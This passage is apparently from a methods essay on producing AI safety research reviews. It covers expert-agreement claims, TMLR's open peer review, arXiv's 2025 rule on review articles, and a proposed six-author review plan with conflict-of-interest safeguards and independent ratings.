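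Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report being encouraged by a "high level of expert agreement" on priorities. That agreement is hard to interpret because a document designed to collect points of agreement will contain a lot of them. An easy improvement would be to ask participants to rate each priority privately before they see the draft, and to publish the spread of ratings. The spread matters because an average of 3 out of 5 could come from general indifference or from a split between ratings of 1 and 5.

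Apollo Research had the final say on the interpretability review because it combined the 29 authors' views into one text. This arrangement got a long paper finished, but it gives sentences the credibility of all 29 authors when some of them may disagree. Signed chapters or short dissents would show which authors support which claims.

### Where the review appears

Publishing in a journal gives people outside the team a chance to object before the review becomes official. The interpretability review appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in September. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a paper receives three public reviews, followed by a discussion. Reviewers can give their final recommendations after at least two weeks. An action editor then accepts the paper, accepts it with minor revisions or rejects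 it. Rejected and withdrawn papers also stay public on the website OpenReview, except those that editors turn away without review.

This openness is more useful to a sceptical reader than the acceptance itself, because anyone can read the reports on the interpretability review and compare its January and September versions. TMLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but that protection was weak here because a preprint with all the names had been public for months. TMLR also asks reviewers whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether some readers would find it interesting, but not how important the topic is. Reviewers can therefore catch an unfair description of a rival method, but they will not settle whether interpretability deserves more funding than other agendas.

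Since 31 October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, the preprint server where most AI papers first appear, has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media overstated the change when it reported that arXiv would no longer accept such papers at all. The server's stated reason was a flood of low-effort papers, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule was not aimed at conflicts of interest, and a slanted review can pass it if the peer reviewers share the slant.

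If the rule had existed a year earlier, the interpretability review could not have appeared on arXiv until about eight months after it did. That is a long wait in a field where one company changed its view of sparse autoencoders two months after the preprint came out. The rule also covers only one section of arXiv. Stanford University's library invites the university's researchers to post their reviews in the Stanford Digital Repository instead, and an AI company can put a review on its own website the same day. The rule will therefore affect independent authors who depended on arXiv for readers more than large organisations with their own audience.

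It is unclear how strictly the rule applies to government-backed documents. The International AI Safety Report 2026 and the second Singapore Consensus both appeared on arXiv after it took effect. The opening pages of both describe rounds of expert comment but don't mention acceptance by a journal or conference. Perhaps arXiv classed them as something other than review articles. Anyone planning a similar document should ask arXiv's moderators before promising a funder that it will appear there.

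### A plan for a team of six

Suppose a foundation wants a review of interpretability, AI control, amplified oversight, robustness and agent foundations to help it decide which agendas to fund. The review team has six people.

| Author | Background | Job |
|---|---|---|
| A | Runs systematic reviews in medicine, has no AI papers | First author, sets the criteria for including papers, judges all five agendas |
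| B | Machine-learning academic with no papers on the five agendas | Last author, judges all five agendas |
| C | Studies sparse autoencoders at a university | Describes interpretability, challenges robustness |
| D | Works on control at a non-profit that the foundation has funded | Describes control, challenges amplified oversight |
| E | Studies robustness, took a consulting fee from a frontier lab last year | Describes robustness, challenges interpretability |
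| F | Worked on debate at a frontier lab until four years ago | Describes amplified oversight, challenges control |

C and D wrote a paper together last year, so neither is assigned to challenge the other's agenda. Only E has a recent financial tie. F left her employer more than 36 months ago and has sold her shares, but her allegiance to debate does not expire, so she does not judge it. If she had kept the shares, four of the six would be free of financial conflicts. That is exactly two-thirds, but just under the 67% that Cochrane's policy also gives as its threshold.

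In the first month, everyone declares their interests and allegiances, and A publishes the criteria for including papers. Each describer and the challenger then agree on what would count as success for the agenda. For example, C and E might define success as interpretability tools finding a flaw in a model that ordinary testing had missed. They write this down before A starts searching for papers, so that neither can change the standard after seeing the results.

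A searches for papers and picks 20 for each agenda. The specialists may point out missing ones, but A decides. For each agenda, A and B read a two-page description, a one-page challenge and the 20 papers. They rate the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5 without consulting each other, and the review prints both ratings. If A gives control a 2 and B gives it a 4, an average of 3 would hide their disagreement from the foundation.

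No author works on agent foundations, so the team pays a researcher in that area to write and sign the description, and asks a critic to write the challenge. These pages are also a check on the other chapters. If the outsiders' pages look much harsher or kinder than the authors' own, the team probably did not hold its own agendas to the same standard.

The draft then goes online for four weeks. The team invites two commenters for each agenda, one who works on it and one who doubts it, and asks the frontier labs to correct factual errors about their own research. The team publishes all the comments with its replies. The foundation sees the draft on the same day as everyone else and has no right to change it. A puts both terms in the contract because the foundation has already funded D's employer. A makes the final decisions on the text, but any author may add a signed dissent of up to 300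 words next to the verdict they disagree with.

The team posts the finished review in a university repository, with a note that it has not yet passed peer review, and submits it to a journal the same week. The team posts it to arXiv only after a journal accepts it. Meanwhile, the foundation can use the ratings, with the dissents and comments next to them.

Judging is the most expensive part, because two people reading 100 papers at two hours each need 400 hours, two and a half times what the Shallow review spent on about 80 entries. If the foundation cannot pay for that, the team should halve the hours by cutting the papers to ten per agenda rather than dropping a judge, because with a single judge nobody could tell a considered rating from a personal preference.
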